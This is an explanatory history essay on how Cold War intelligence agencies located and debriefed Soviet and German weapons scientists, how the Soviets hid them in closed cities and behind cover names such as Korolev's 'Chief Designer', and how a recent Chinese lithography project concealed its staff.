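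Its best-known feat used a public document, the 1951 Moscow telephone book. The staff re-sorted the alphabetical listings by number and by street address, so that they could look up a building and find out who worked there. They already had the address of "Laboratory No. 2 of the Academy of Sciences" from a 1944 newspaper clipping. Several hundred people were listed under three telephone numbers at that address, including Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and Georgy Flerov, the physicist who had inferred from the missing papers on fission that the American work was secret.

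The list also corrected a Soviet defector, nicknamed Gong by the Americans, who had said in 1949 that Isaak Kikoin worked on isotope separation at Laboratory No. 3. The list placed Kikoin at Laboratory No. 2. Since Kikoin had recruited Hertz in Germany in 1945, this also connected someone the Americans had been following for years with the central laboratory of the Soviet programme.

Tracking the officials who looked after the Germans was sometimes as useful as tracking the Germans. In an intercepted letter to his son in March 1946, Hertz named a go-between in Berlin as Lieutenant Colonel "Cedenko". In 1950 another Soviet defector, "Icarus", supplied the correct spelling, Sidenko. The CIA then found that a P. M. Sidenko, presumably the same man, had worked for the Soviet trade mission in New York between December 1946 and June 1948. His group there bought about $3 million worth of goods,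 apparently for the atomic programme, but he had left by the time the CIA made the connection.

The Berlin office was a better source. It handled the scientists' mail at one address and special purchases at another. In 1952 and 1953 the CIA showed that the office was expediting orders for several million square feet of very fine nickel wire mesh a year. At least one shipment went by air to a Moscow warehouse that Icarus had identified as belonging to the atomic programme. The only plausible use for the mesh in such a programme was in diffusion barriers.

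### Operation Dragon

Agents could rarely get past Soviet security, so from about 1947 the Americans and British planned to wait until the Germans went home, as they presumably would one day, and then persuade them to come west and talk. The seven groups therefore also served as a recruiting list, since the aim was to get adequate representatives of each. In 1951 the two countries extended the plan to all German scientists in the Soviet Union under the name Operation Dragon. Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, adds that the British invented the name and called the effort to encourage returning scientists to defect "Dragon Return".

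The Soviet authorities made specialists spend a cooling-off period on unclassified work before they could leave, so that their knowledge would go stale. For the scientists, this lasted two to three years, depending on the account. Prisoners of war who had worked in the laboratories began to come home in mid-1954, and most of the scientists followed in the spring of 1955.

Lowenhaupt writes that Hertz, von Ardenne, Vollmer and several others would not respond to Western approaches, but many people who had worked for them did. Riehl defected as soon as he learned that he could not keep his Stalin Prize money. Heinz Barwich, who had worked with Hertz on the theory of diffusion plants, did not defect until 1964. In 1957, over dinner in Amsterdam with American nuclear experts and a naval intelligence official, he said that he had promised the Soviets to keep his knowledge secret, and the Americans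 changed the subject.

Lowenhaupt was impressed by how much interrogators could recover after the cooling-off. Members of the Born group, who did not know of the reactor near Kyshtym, said that their radioactive "soup" came from a place called Teche. According to CIA files, Teche was a village that had disappeared from the official Soviet list of administrative centres in 1950, and earlier interrogations of prisoners had placed the reactor in the same area. The Germans' mathematical theory of gaseous diffusion seemed familiar to the Americans, and a comparison with Klaus Fuchs's wartime papers showed that the Germans had got it from him.

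Several of the Germans had visited a plant in the Urals that used their barriers. They did not know its name and called it Kefirstadt, after the fermented milk they drank there. The debriefings showed that it was Verkh Neyvinsk, which the CIA had known only as an atomic site of uncertain purpose.

The CIA put all this together in a report of January 1957. It judged that the Germans had probably sped up Soviet production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months, and credited them with what were probably the second and third types of barrier in the diffusion plants. An appendix listed Soviet staff whom the returnees remembered at each site, down to glassblowers and a dentist. According to the report, the Germans could see little of the Soviet work. Soviet teams worked in parallel on the same problems and received the Germans' data, but seldom if ever gave them any in return. The Germans were never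 allowed to learn much about the production plants.

Their testimony was least reliable about what happened to their work afterwards. The CIA believed that a heavy-water plant at Norilsk, built on the Vollmer group's research, had raised Soviet capacity so much that the Soviets were considering two very large new reactors. Oleynikov found that contaminated ammonia caused foaming in the plant, that it ran irregularly and was very expensive to operate, and that the Soviets closed it in 1962.

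### The test that came early

The trace helped somewhat before the first Soviet bomb. Lowenhaupt says that its early results encouraged the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test explosion two years before anyone expected one. The Americans detected the first Soviet test, held on 29 August 1949, but Steury shows that the CIA had for nearly three years been predicting a later date.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
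| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The last estimate appeared five days before the test. More analysis had moved the CIA further from the right answer.

Some of the analysts' evidence for an earlier date came from following Riehl. His presence at Elektrostal suggested that the Soviets were making uranium metal there. In January 1947 a source at the Bitterfeld chemical works in East Germany reported that it was producing 30 tons a month of distilled calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from its oxide. That was enough to make about 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The United States was making 3 to 5 tons of distilled calcium a year. That July, shipping papers showed three railway wagons of the calcium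 going to Elektrostal.

In June 1947 CIA analysts recognised that the calcium implied two large reactors for making plutonium, but then decided that the Soviet Union lacked the ore to supply them, because prewar geological surveys showed only small reserves. They estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, and trusted those figures over the evidence from the shipments.

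The Soviets had enough uranium for a first bomb, by their own figures. According to Oleynikov, the first Soviet research reactor needed 46 tons of uranium and the first production reactor 150 tons. The 514 tons of oxide contained roughly twice as much uranium as the two reactors needed together. Soviet search teams found about 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds in Germany in 1945, so the material the Soviets took from Germany probably mattered more than the scientists did.

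After the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence complained of "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence". Lowenhaupt blamed hubris for the neglect of the Bitterfeld evidence. Steury suggests that scientists used to hard data may have been uncomfortable with reports from secret sources. He also argues that the Germans' expertise should have worried the analysts more because Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb, but this argument is weak given what Alsos had found.

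Closer attention to the Germans would have only partly corrected the estimate. They had finished the basic work on uranium metal by mid-1946 and had no direct part in plutonium production or weapon design. Analysts could have inferred from their movements that the Soviets had passed an early stage, but not how fast Kurchatov was completing the later ones.

Lowenhaupt also claims that, after 1955, analysts could not have understood photographs of the Soviet uranium plants from American U-2 spy planes without what the Germans had told them. He was defending his own work, but the claim is plausible. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, ranks aerial photography and the sampling of radioactive debris as the best American sources on the Soviet programme. He also says that the Americans struggled to learn what went on inside buildings they could easily see from above, and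 that much of their initial information about sites, people and technical directions came from the Germans.

### The centrifuges at Kefirstadt

One group at Sukhumi, under the physicist Max Steenbeck, had worked on the gas centrifuge. The machine spins uranium gas very fast, so the heavier molecules move outwards and the lighter ones, which a bomb needs, stay nearer the centre. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian the Soviets had found in a prison camp, ran the experiments. Lowenhaupt listed the centrifuge among several methods the Germans had studied at Sukhumi, and concluded that "none of these were actually put into practice" for separating uranium.

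According to Bukharin, the Soviets opened a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957, were running the first part of a much larger one by 1962, and had completed it by 1964. In a National Intelligence Estimate of July 1964, US intelligence judged that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely because the Soviet diffusion plants were already so large. The centrifuges were at Novouralsk, the closed city that the CIA called Verkh Neyvinsk and the Germans called Kefirstadt. The Americans had identified the town from the Germans' testimony and photographed it from the air, but they still did not know what was in it.

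The debriefings were accurate about what the Germans had seen. The Soviets moved the centrifuge research to Leningrad in 1952, and that autumn they took the Germans at Sukhumi off classified work. The pilot plant opened in 1957. Zippe and his colleagues could say that nobody had built a centrifuge plant while they were there, but they could not know what Soviet engineers did with the design afterwards. Lowenhaupt took the lack of later information to mean that the project had ended. The cooling-off period had therefore worked better than he thought, even though the Germans still remembered technical details.

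There was one possible hint in where people were. In its report of January 1957 the CIA named Steenbeck as one of three notable Germans who were still in the Soviet Union after nearly all the others had gone home. The other two were Thiessen and Pose, who had worked on barriers and reactors, so Steenbeck's absence was hardly specific to centrifuges. The agency expected all three back within months. (Lowenhaupt's later account has Steenbeck and Pose returning in 1955 with everyone else, which is probably a slip.)

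Zippe went home and patented the centrifuge in the West. Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, regarded this as plagiarism of a Soviet invention. He wrote that the managers of the atomic programme learned of the patents and decided to say nothing, because a protest would have revealed their own work on centrifuges.

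## How do states hide where their weapons scientists are?

By the time Soviet managers kept quiet about the centrifuge patents, their programme had been hiding its staff for more than a decade. Some of its specialists lived in fenced towns, while others worked in institutes that looked ordinary from the street. Officials also kept the names of leading rocket designers out of print. Western analysts eventually saw through much of this, but they were better at finding a fenced town than at learning who worked in it.

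### Closed cities

Bukharin lists ten closed nuclear cities that the Soviet Union founded between 1946 and 1957. Until the early 1990s, officials referred to each one in non-secret documents by the name of a nearby town and a number, while the CIA used its own names.

| Name today | Soviet cover name | CIA's name | Founded | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | Sarova | 1946 | Weapon design |
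| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | Verkh-Neivinsk | 1946 | Enriched uranium |
| Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-65 | Kyshtym | 1947 | Plutonium |
| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | Nizhnaya Tura | 1947 | Enriched uranium, then warhead assembly |
| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | Tomsk | 1949 | Plutonium and enriched uranium |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | Dodonovo | 1950 | Plutonium |
| Trekhgorny | Zlatoust-36 | Yuryuzan | 1952 | Warhead assembly |
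| Zarechny | Penza-19 | Penza | 1955 | Warhead assembly |
| Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | Zaozerniy | 1956 | Enriched uranium |
| Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | Kasli | 1957 | Weapon design |

Planners put the cities in dense forest deep inside the country, partly to hide them and partly to help them survive an atomic attack. Secrecy also decided where the first plutonium plant went. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov wrote to Lavrenti Beria, who ran the project for Stalin, that cooling towers at the proposed site would give off a lot of steam, especially in winter. A plant beside a lake would not need the towers. The main objection was that enemy pilots could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape. The plant was built at Lake Kyzyltash, in what is now Ozersk.

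At Sarov, double fences surrounded 232 square kilometres containing a town, woods and several isolated technical areas with their own fences and armed patrols. In a zone outside the fences, every resident needed a permit, and other people could not stay overnight or even pick mushrooms.

New arrivals signed an agreement not to reveal the names of nearby towns, rivers and lakes, the routes into the area, or anything else that could help someone find the city. Western analysts located the German scientists from much the same details in their letters home. Censors read all the mail, and residents could not make private telephone calls to the outside. At first they could leave only on business, or on rare occasions for medical treatment or a family emergency. By 1954 directors could let selected workers out for holidays, but anyone who agreed to stay in the city instead got a bonus of half a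 month's salary. From 1957 every resident had a pass to leave for a day at any time.

The builders were harder to control than the scientists. Prisoners from at least 15 labour camps worked on the nuclear sites, more than 20,000 of them at Ozersk alone in late 1947. The security police, later called the KGB, had a policy of sending only prisoners with at least three years left to serve. After construction, the prisoners finished their sentences at the remote Vorkuta camps, and the authorities then sent them to the far north or Central Asia. Some could return to central Russia from 1955. This was much harsher than the Germans' cooling-off period of two or three years of unclassified work. It also started a rumour in the camps, reported by a journalist whom Bukharin quotes, that a nuclear assignment was effectively a death sentence. Soldiers who had worked on the sites signed 25-year non-disclosure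 agreements, and the KGB was supposed to hire them as civilians for other secret projects.

By 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre that produced plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as well as the weapons laboratory at Sarov and several warhead plants. Fences and censorship kept spies out but could not hide the towns from overhead cameras. Still, the Americans learned of Lesnoy in 1959 and only later worked out what it did.

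### Ordinary institutes

The programme also had research and design laboratories in Moscow and other open cities, and the KGB helped nuclear facilities invent cover stories. Bukharin thinks it is unclear whether the CIA knew in the 1960s about the institutes and factories in Moscow, Yekaterinburg, Novosibirsk and Nizhny Novgorod that worked on the non-nuclear parts of warheads. These sites looked much like other institutes and factories, so analysts could learn little from aerial photographs.

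An ordinary institute hides people well because nobody has to disappear. Physicists often take jobs at institutes, so a move to one in Moscow is little evidence of weapons work (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). But staff who live in the open have neighbours, telephones and outside colleagues. The Moscow telephone book exposed the staff of Laboratory No. 2, even though the laboratory's full name made it sound like any other part of the Academy of Sciences. A university post, which Iran later used as cover for weapons researchers, can leave a trace in lecture lists like the ones Peierls had read.

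### The Chief Designer

The Soviet authorities hid some weapons scientists more strictly than others. *Soviet rocket man was known in West* (Siddiqi, 2008) contrasts Kurchatov, who was widely known and even travelled to the West, with the rocket designer Sergei Korolev. Korolev could publish under his own name until about October 1957, when the missile whose development he had led launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. After that, the Soviet press called him only the Chief Designer.

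This was deliberate, but Soviet officials gave two reasons for it. In 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that the state could not publish such people's names or pictures because enemy agents might be sent to "destroy these outstanding people". His son Sergei, writing fifty years after Sputnik in Stabroek News' *The making of Sputnik* (2007), recalled another reason. The KGB chief, Ivan Serov, had told him that there was no real need to hide Korolev's name, but that the enemy had limited resources and might as well waste them on finding it out. The two reasons are compatible. If Serov did hope to waste the CIA's time, he seems to have had little success, because Siddiqi found very few references to Korolev in the agency's declassified records.

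The CIA already had most of what it needed to identify him. In a 1953 report on Soviet missiles, it listed a "Korolov" only as a former deputy at Bleicherode, a German town where Soviet engineers had studied captured rockets. By 1960, after more interviews with returning German specialists, it reported general agreement that a Colonel Sergei P. Korolev was the most talented Soviet engineer at the main missile institute. It knew he was a chief designer as of 1951 but not what he had done since, because the Germans could describe only the years they had seen. The same limit misled Lowenhaupt about the centrifuges.

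Korolev also wrote for the newspaper Pravda as "Professor K. Sergeyev", a rearrangement of his own name. Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, used his patronymic as a surname and signed himself "Professor G. V. Petrovich". Korolev's articles were very general, but they typically anticipated what the Soviet space programme would do in the following year, so readers could have learned something from them without knowing who Sergeyev was.

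Several people in the West named Korolev before he died. Grigoriy Tokayev, a Soviet air force officer who had defected to Britain, told the British Interplanetary Society in September 1961 that Korolev was one of the chief designers behind Sputnik and the Vostok spaceships. He was right, but few people paid attention. Tokayev also later exaggerated his own part in Soviet rocketry. In November 1963, Western correspondents at the wedding of two cosmonauts heard that two important space scientists, S. P. Korolev and V. P. Glushko, were among the guests. Theodore Shabad of the New York Times then named both men as likely leaders of the programme, but could not say which was which.

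In 1964 researchers at the Library of Congress in Washington settled the question with published sources. Their main clue was an essay in a Soviet book of 1962, which the censors had passed. The essay was about the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who lived in the town of Kaluga. Its author, Mikhail Arlazorov, left out the Chief Designer's name but mentioned three facts about him:

- He had given a paper at a 1935 conference in Moscow on rocket vehicles for studying the upper atmosphere.
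- In the early 1930s he had belonged to GIRD, a rocketry group, whose members described him to Tsiolkovsky as their best engineer.
- He had sent Tsiolkovsky a copy of his recent book without a return address, and Tsiolkovsky had asked GIRD for the address so that he could thank him.

The researchers found only two major Soviet books on rocket technology from 1934 and 1935, one by Mikhail Tikhonravov and the other by Korolev. Tikhonravov had met Tsiolkovsky and corresponded with him, so Tsiolkovsky would hardly have needed his address. That left Korolev, who had also been at the 1935 conference. This answer could have been wrong if the researchers had missed a third book or thought it too minor to count, so they checked it against several hundred other publications and found nothing that contradicted it.

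Soviet officials began hiding Korolev too late. They stopped printing his name in 1957, but what he and others had published in the 1930s, when nobody had a reason to hide him, was still available. Removing his name from the 1962 essay also did little good, because the remaining details fitted only him.

This let Western readers look up Korolev's earlier career, but it did not show where he worked or what he was building next. In November 1965 the New York Times named Korolev and Glushko again, and Fortune magazine identified Korolev as the Chief Designer eight days before he died on 14 January 1966. Soviet officials then confirmed who he was. They usually named defence designers only after their deaths, so an obituary could be a good source on who had run a programme, but it came far too late to serve as a warning. They made an exception for Glushko, naming him in 1971 while he was still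 designing spacecraft.

### The man taken for the father of Sputnik

With Korolev out of sight, foreigners looked for someone else to credit, and many chose Leonid Sedov, a specialist in gas dynamics. In the autumn of 1954 the Soviet Academy of Sciences had created a commission on "interplanetary communications", meaning space travel, and in April 1955 a Moscow evening newspaper named Sedov as its chairman. According to Siddiqi, in *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*, the commission had very little influence over the space programme, and none of its members had a direct connection with the missile work. It collected proposals for experiments that future satellites might carry. Korolev seems to have attended one meeting, to ask what the commission was doing.

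Sedov became famous because of a press conference. On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch small satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme planned for 1957 and 1958. Four days later Sedov, who was in Copenhagen for an astronautical congress, told about 50 journalists at the Soviet embassy that a satellite launch would be possible within two years. Sputnik went up two years and two months later. Time magazine later described him as the "nearest to being official chief" of the Soviet programme, though it said nobody knew for sure who deserved the credit.

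Siddiqi thinks it quite unlikely that Sedov spoke on his own authority, but nobody in Moscow had yet approved a particular satellite project. Korolev got spoken approval only on 30 August, four weeks after the press conference, and a formal decree the following January. An analyst who took Sedov's announcement to mean that the Soviet Union was already building a satellite would have been wrong, since construction began only in March 1956. The announcement was a fairly good indication of what the government would do, but Sedov's job was a poor indication of who would do the work. The worldwide press interest in the two announcements may have helped Korolev get his project approved.

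The CIA, like Western journalists, overestimated Sedov's role. As late as April 1961, the month of Yuri Gagarin's flight, it claimed that his commission directed the Soviet space programme. Siddiqi calls the commission a cover institution that the Soviets used to publicise their part in the Geophysical Year. The Soviets did choose to let Sedov talk to foreigners while they hid Korolev, and the journalist Yaroslav Golovanov later wrote that such spokesmen had signed so many secrecy undertakings that they "uttered only banalities". But the idea that Sedov was the father of Sputnik seems to have been mostly the West's own mistake. He spoke abroad in very general terms about the future of space exploration, and Western newspapers took him for a technical leader because he was the person they could interview. Some still called him the father of Sputnik in 1968, two years after the Soviet Union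 had identified Korolev.

### False names in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes specialists who have false names even at work. They are part of a secret project in Shenzhen to copy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML. Only ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuits on the most advanced computer chips, including those used for artificial intelligence. The United States has been pressing the Netherlands since 2018 to keep the machines out of China. The engineers do not build weapons, but according to the report the project is classified as a matter of national security.

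Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025. It generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. One veteran engineer was surprised that his signing bonus came with an identity card in a false name. Inside the building, he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by those names. Another source independently confirmed that recruits received false cards to conceal their identities from other workers in the building.

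The aliases would hide the engineers from a junior technician or a visiting supplier, but not from one another, and anyone who recognised a former colleague could describe the team to a journalist. The project's partner, the electronics company Huawei, also has arrangements that resemble the closed cities on a smaller scale. Employees on its semiconductor teams often sleep on site and may not go home during the working week, and the company keeps teams apart so that few people know the scope of the work.

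Much of the recruitment happened in public. China began an aggressive drive for semiconductor experts abroad in 2019, and government policy documents offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. One research institute involved advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, was among those who took posts in China, and his team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on extreme ultraviolet light sources in 18 months. He was therefore easy to find, and Reuters does not report that he used another name.

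The retirement of some Chinese-born ASML engineers to China would have been weak evidence on its own, since people often retire to the country where they grew up. The false identity cards are much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone needs one for an ordinary job. But outsiders could not learn about the cards until someone talked, so the case depends on a few anonymous people. Later articles add little confirmation. Mint's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* (July 2026) and The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* (October 2026) both credit Reuters for the story of the ASML team.

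The sources may also be wrong about how far the project has got. The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. According to Mint, most experts think that the 2028 target is unrealistic and that a working machine could take a decade, although they concede that China is moving faster than they expected. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who has an obvious reason to reassure investors, told them in October 2026 that the likelihood of major Chinese competition was "still pretty low", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026).

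In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one of the company's extreme ultraviolet machines had reached China. The department has published no evidence. ASML replied that it knew where all 340 of its machines were, including 26 retired ones, and that none was in China, according to News.at's *Hat China die wichtigste Maschine der Welt ergattert?*. ASML monitors the machines online, but European privacy laws limit how far it can track its former engineers, and it told Reuters that it could not restrict where they worked.

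The engineers may matter more than a smuggled machine would. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine could speed up learning about its components and reveal some design choices. But it could not transfer the experience ASML gained through trial and error, its relationships with suppliers, or the ability to maintain the equipment and fit thousands of processes together. Former employees bring some of that experience with them, and Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. In July 2026 the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies rated the Dutch chip industry at very high risk of Chinese interference and called for stricter vetting at sites like ASML's, according to *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference*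 (James, 2026). Vetting may keep some people away from the technology, but it helps less once an engineer has retired with the knowledge.

Secret projects can still leave traces in ordinary records. In July 2026, while looking into Chinese production of an older type of lithography tool, Reuters found from corporate and recruitment records that two companies, Aishengna and Yuliangsheng, shared an address in Shanghai. A shared address alone shows only that the two firms are probably connected. The CIA's staff had earlier used the Moscow telephone book in much the same way.

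## What does it mean when a state recruits another country's weapons scientists?

The Shenzhen lithography project hired former ASML engineers a few at a time, whereas in 1945 the Allies competed for the weapons specialists of an entire defeated country. *Serving Two Dictators* (Mick, 2010) describes special task forces that were hunting for German experts before the war had ended. The Allies wanted these experts for their knowledge, not to punish them, and cared about as much about keeping that knowledge from other countries.

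A government that hires a rocket engineer may want to build rockets or only to keep him from a rival, and outsiders find it hard to tell which. Britain held German atomic scientists at Farm Hall mainly to keep them out of Soviet reach.

### Offers, detention and a night of trains

The United States recruited German specialists under Project Paperclip. The best known were Wernher von Braun and the leading engineers from his team, who had developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*, some specialists joined the Western powers willingly, while others did so under pressure, for example after the Allies detained them. About 160 leading German missile specialists went to work for the Americans, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Soviets Run Their Missile Program*. Mick says the Western Allies took home only a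 few hundred specialists across all fields because they preferred to work from captured documents. That may be true only of the first years, since histories of Paperclip follow it into the 1950s.

The Soviet Union also began with offers. Hardly any of the V-2's designers were left in its occupation zone, so its recruiters looked in the other zones too. According to the editor's foreword to *Gorodomlya Island*, a memoir by the German aerodynamicist Albring, they tried and failed to recruit von Braun. They did persuade Helmut Gröttrup, his former deputy for radio control. By August 1945 the Soviet administration had set up an institute in its zone to rebuild the V-2, and it let Gröttrup choose his staff. Germans who joined got housing, ample rations and good pay, which were almost impossible to find elsewhere. Soviet officials told them the rockets would carry mail or explore space. Their contracts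 allowed them to resign if the work moved to the Soviet Union.

In May 1946 Stalin signed a secret order to expand the rocket work and move it to the Soviet Union late that year. Weapons work in Germany broke the Allies' Yalta agreement and was becoming harder for the Soviets to hide. The security police compiled lists of useful Germans. About two weeks before the move, Ivan Serov, who later ran the KGB, received a list of 2,200 specialists, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*.

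Early on 22 October 1946, soldiers arrived at the specialists' homes. At each house, a security officer with an interpreter told the half-asleep family to pack for the journey, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. The Soviets called the operation Osoaviakhim, after a 1930s society for aviation and rocketry enthusiasts. They put close to 7,000 people, including wives and children, on 92 trains and told them their contracts no longer applied. Officials showed Albring and a few others an order for a five-year stay. Most of the specialists did not know how long they would be away or whether they would return.

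Mick estimates that about 2,300 experts were taken that night, and around 3,000 in total between 1945 and 1947. Almost all had technical training, but only a minority had a university degree, so calling them all scientists is misleading. The Soviets encouraged them to bring their families and furniture, whereas von Braun's team went to the United States without their families.

Where a specialist ended up was weak evidence of his loyalties. Manfred von Ardenne, who led one of the atomic groups near Sukhumi, had written to the Americans offering his services, but the Red Army reached Berlin first. Heinz Barwich, who went to the Soviet Union by choice, explained that he was thirty-three and jobless, with three small children and a fourth on the way. The aircraft engine designer Ferdinand Brandner, an ardent National Socialist, worked hard for the Soviets because he hoped they would let him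 go home sooner.

### What the Soviet lists revealed

The Soviet government had decided in advance how many Germans each branch of industry would get. The figures below combine RussianSpaceWeb's account with that of Aviation of World War II, a Russian aviation site.

| Field or ministry | Specialists planned |
| --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 1,250 |
| Armaments | About 500 |
| Communications equipment | 350 |
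| Agricultural machine-building | 30 |
| Shipbuilding | 25 |

These figures add up to 2,155, close to the 2,200 on Serov's list. They are a good guide to what the Soviet government wanted, because it chose people by speciality and had a limited number of places for them. Well over half of the people were chosen for aircraft work.

By that measure, missiles were a much smaller interest, even though the Soviet leadership was putting vast resources into rockets. The CIA's October 1954 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field*, put the number of German scientists and technicians in the Soviet Union at 3,500, of whom roughly 400, or about one in nine, were missile specialists. The size of each group partly reflected how many Germans were available, and the Americans had already taken most of the V-2's leading designers.

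The names of the ministries could also mislead. The Soviet ministry of agricultural machine-building, which was assigned 30 people, worked on solid-fuel rockets and the Henschel Hs 293, a German guided missile.

Western observers could easily see that thousands of Germans had vanished overnight, but by then the Soviets had been working on the V-2 in Germany for more than a year. By 1946 almost a third of the staff at their main rocket works there were Soviet specialists in uniform, who had been learning alongside the Germans. An analyst who dated the missile programme from the Germans' disappearance would have placed its start too late and underestimated how much the Soviets already knew.

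The sweep was also weak evidence of how much Soviet engineers depended on the Germans. A government might take 400 missile specialists because it could not build a missile without them, because they would save it a year or two, or because it wanted to question them thoroughly and then send them home.

The best evidence on this was a secret order of 31 August 1946, seven weeks before the trains left, in which the Soviet minister of armaments created a branch of NII-88, the new rocket institute near Moscow. According to RussianSpaceWeb, he wanted the branch to employ the German engineers while keeping them away from the rest of the institute's rocket work. So the Soviets had already decided to isolate the Germans when they deported them. An observer could have guessed from the order that the Germans would play a limited part, but might well have concluded the opposite from the trains alone.

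### What Moscow could learn from Paperclip

The American recruitment was misleading in a different way. According to Mick, the Americans did not yet have a programme for future development and only wanted to benefit from what the Germans knew. A Soviet analyst who saw von Braun's team leave for the United States might have expected work on long-range missiles to start there at once. In 1946 the rocket researchers in the Soviet zone had better working conditions than those in the United States, and Gröttrup had more influence over the scope of his work than von Braun did.

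Recruiting German experts in 1945 was weak evidence of a missile programme because every major victor was doing it. France hired experts in jet propulsion, and Britain also recruited Germans. As an invented example, suppose that a government that intended to build long-range missiles would recruit German rocket engineers nine times out of ten, and that a government that only wanted to study the V-2, or keep its designers from a rival, would do so six times out of ten. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so seeing the recruitment would raise an analyst's estimate that the government intended to build missiles from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. The true figure for the second kind of government could hardly have been very low in 1945.

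What a government did with its recruits was more informative. In the Soviet zone, the Germans had a large staff, a factory that was rebuilding the V-2 and a minister who took an interest in them. In the United States, von Braun had to struggle to keep his group together and to win the leading role in improving the V-2.

Soviet intelligence also had better sources on American missiles than the whereabouts of German scientists. In the 1954 estimate, American analysts complained that unclassified publications disclosed their missile programme in considerable detail. The Soviet news agency Tass and a New York bookseller had sent large numbers of these publications to Moscow. In May 1954 Soviet officials in the United States obtained film of the Matador and Nike missiles. A Soviet defector recalled giving a lecture in 1947 on the latest American missiles, including one whose details were classified.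 Scientists' movements are most useful as a warning sign when there is little other evidence, and the Americans were in that position much more often than the Soviets.

### Work on Gorodomlya Island

The Soviets sent many of the rocket specialists to Gorodomlya, a small island in Lake Seliger, about 200 miles north-west of Moscow. The first 73 moved with their families into six wooden apartment buildings at the end of 1946. Others started at NII-88's main site in Podlipki, outside Moscow, but the Soviets later moved them to the island too.

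Barbed wire surrounded Gorodomlya Island, and guards patrolled with dogs. Residents could travel to the nearest town, Ostashkov, by boat in summer and over the ice in winter, but only with an escort. One of them, Kurt Magnus, called the place a "Gulag-de-luxe". According to the CIA's *Rocket and Aircraft Development at Branch No. 1, Institute 88, Gorodomlya Island*, the more important specialists each had a suitcase for secret papers. Every sheet was numbered, and the suitcases had to be locked in one room at night.

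The CIA's *USSR Guided Missiles Development* (1954) summarizes the work of some 150 Germans between 1945 and 1953. The agency marked it as unevaluated information. The Germans' first task was to improve the V-2, and they moved on to more ambitious designs.

| Design | Type | Warhead | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-10 | Heavily modified V-2 | 1,000 kg | 900 km |
| R-14 | Single-stage ballistic missile | 3,000 kg | 3,000 km |
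| R-15 | Winged missile with a ramjet engine | 3,000 kg | 3,000 km |

The group also studied an anti-aircraft rocket. Most of its work was theoretical, but it carried out some of the experiments it had planned to test the new features of its designs.

For Western intelligence, the R-14 was probably more useful as evidence of what the Soviets wanted than of what they could build. The Germans designed it to meet a requirement from Dmitry Ustinov, the minister of armaments, for a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres, enough to reach London from Moscow. They did not learn what happened to their drawings, but they knew what he had asked for. His request did not prove that Soviet designers had the same instructions, but he was unlikely to have made it if he had no interest in such a weapon.

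High-ranking commissions examined the Germans' designs and then left without telling them what would happen next. According to Mick, the Soviets kept the making of rockets for their own experts. Security was one reason, and professional rivalry may have been another. The Soviet rocket engineer Boris Chertok recalled in the Smithsonian account that Sergei Korolev, who wanted his own rocket team, had disliked German participation "from the very beginning" and saw the Germans as potential competitors.

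The Germans also worked less willingly as the years went by. At first many thought that fulfilling the plan sooner would get them home sooner, but when they finished a project, the Soviets paid them a bonus and assigned them a new one. In 1947 and 1948 some specialists on the island began to hold back their ideas, and the authorities responded with tighter controls. Across the German groups, many leading scientists refused new responsibilities after 1949 and wrote letters of protest, hoping to become more trouble than they were worth. At another institute, NII-380, thirteen specialists stayed away from work for a week when their contracts ran out, and went back only after the ministry had extended the contracts by a year.

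The number of recruits is a poor measure of what a state gains from them, because a specialist who realises that a good idea will delay his return home may keep it to himself without outsiders knowing. Von Braun's engineers had more reason to contribute. Mick says they were far more successful, both personally and professionally, than their colleagues in the Soviet Union, though nobody could have taken this for granted in 1946.

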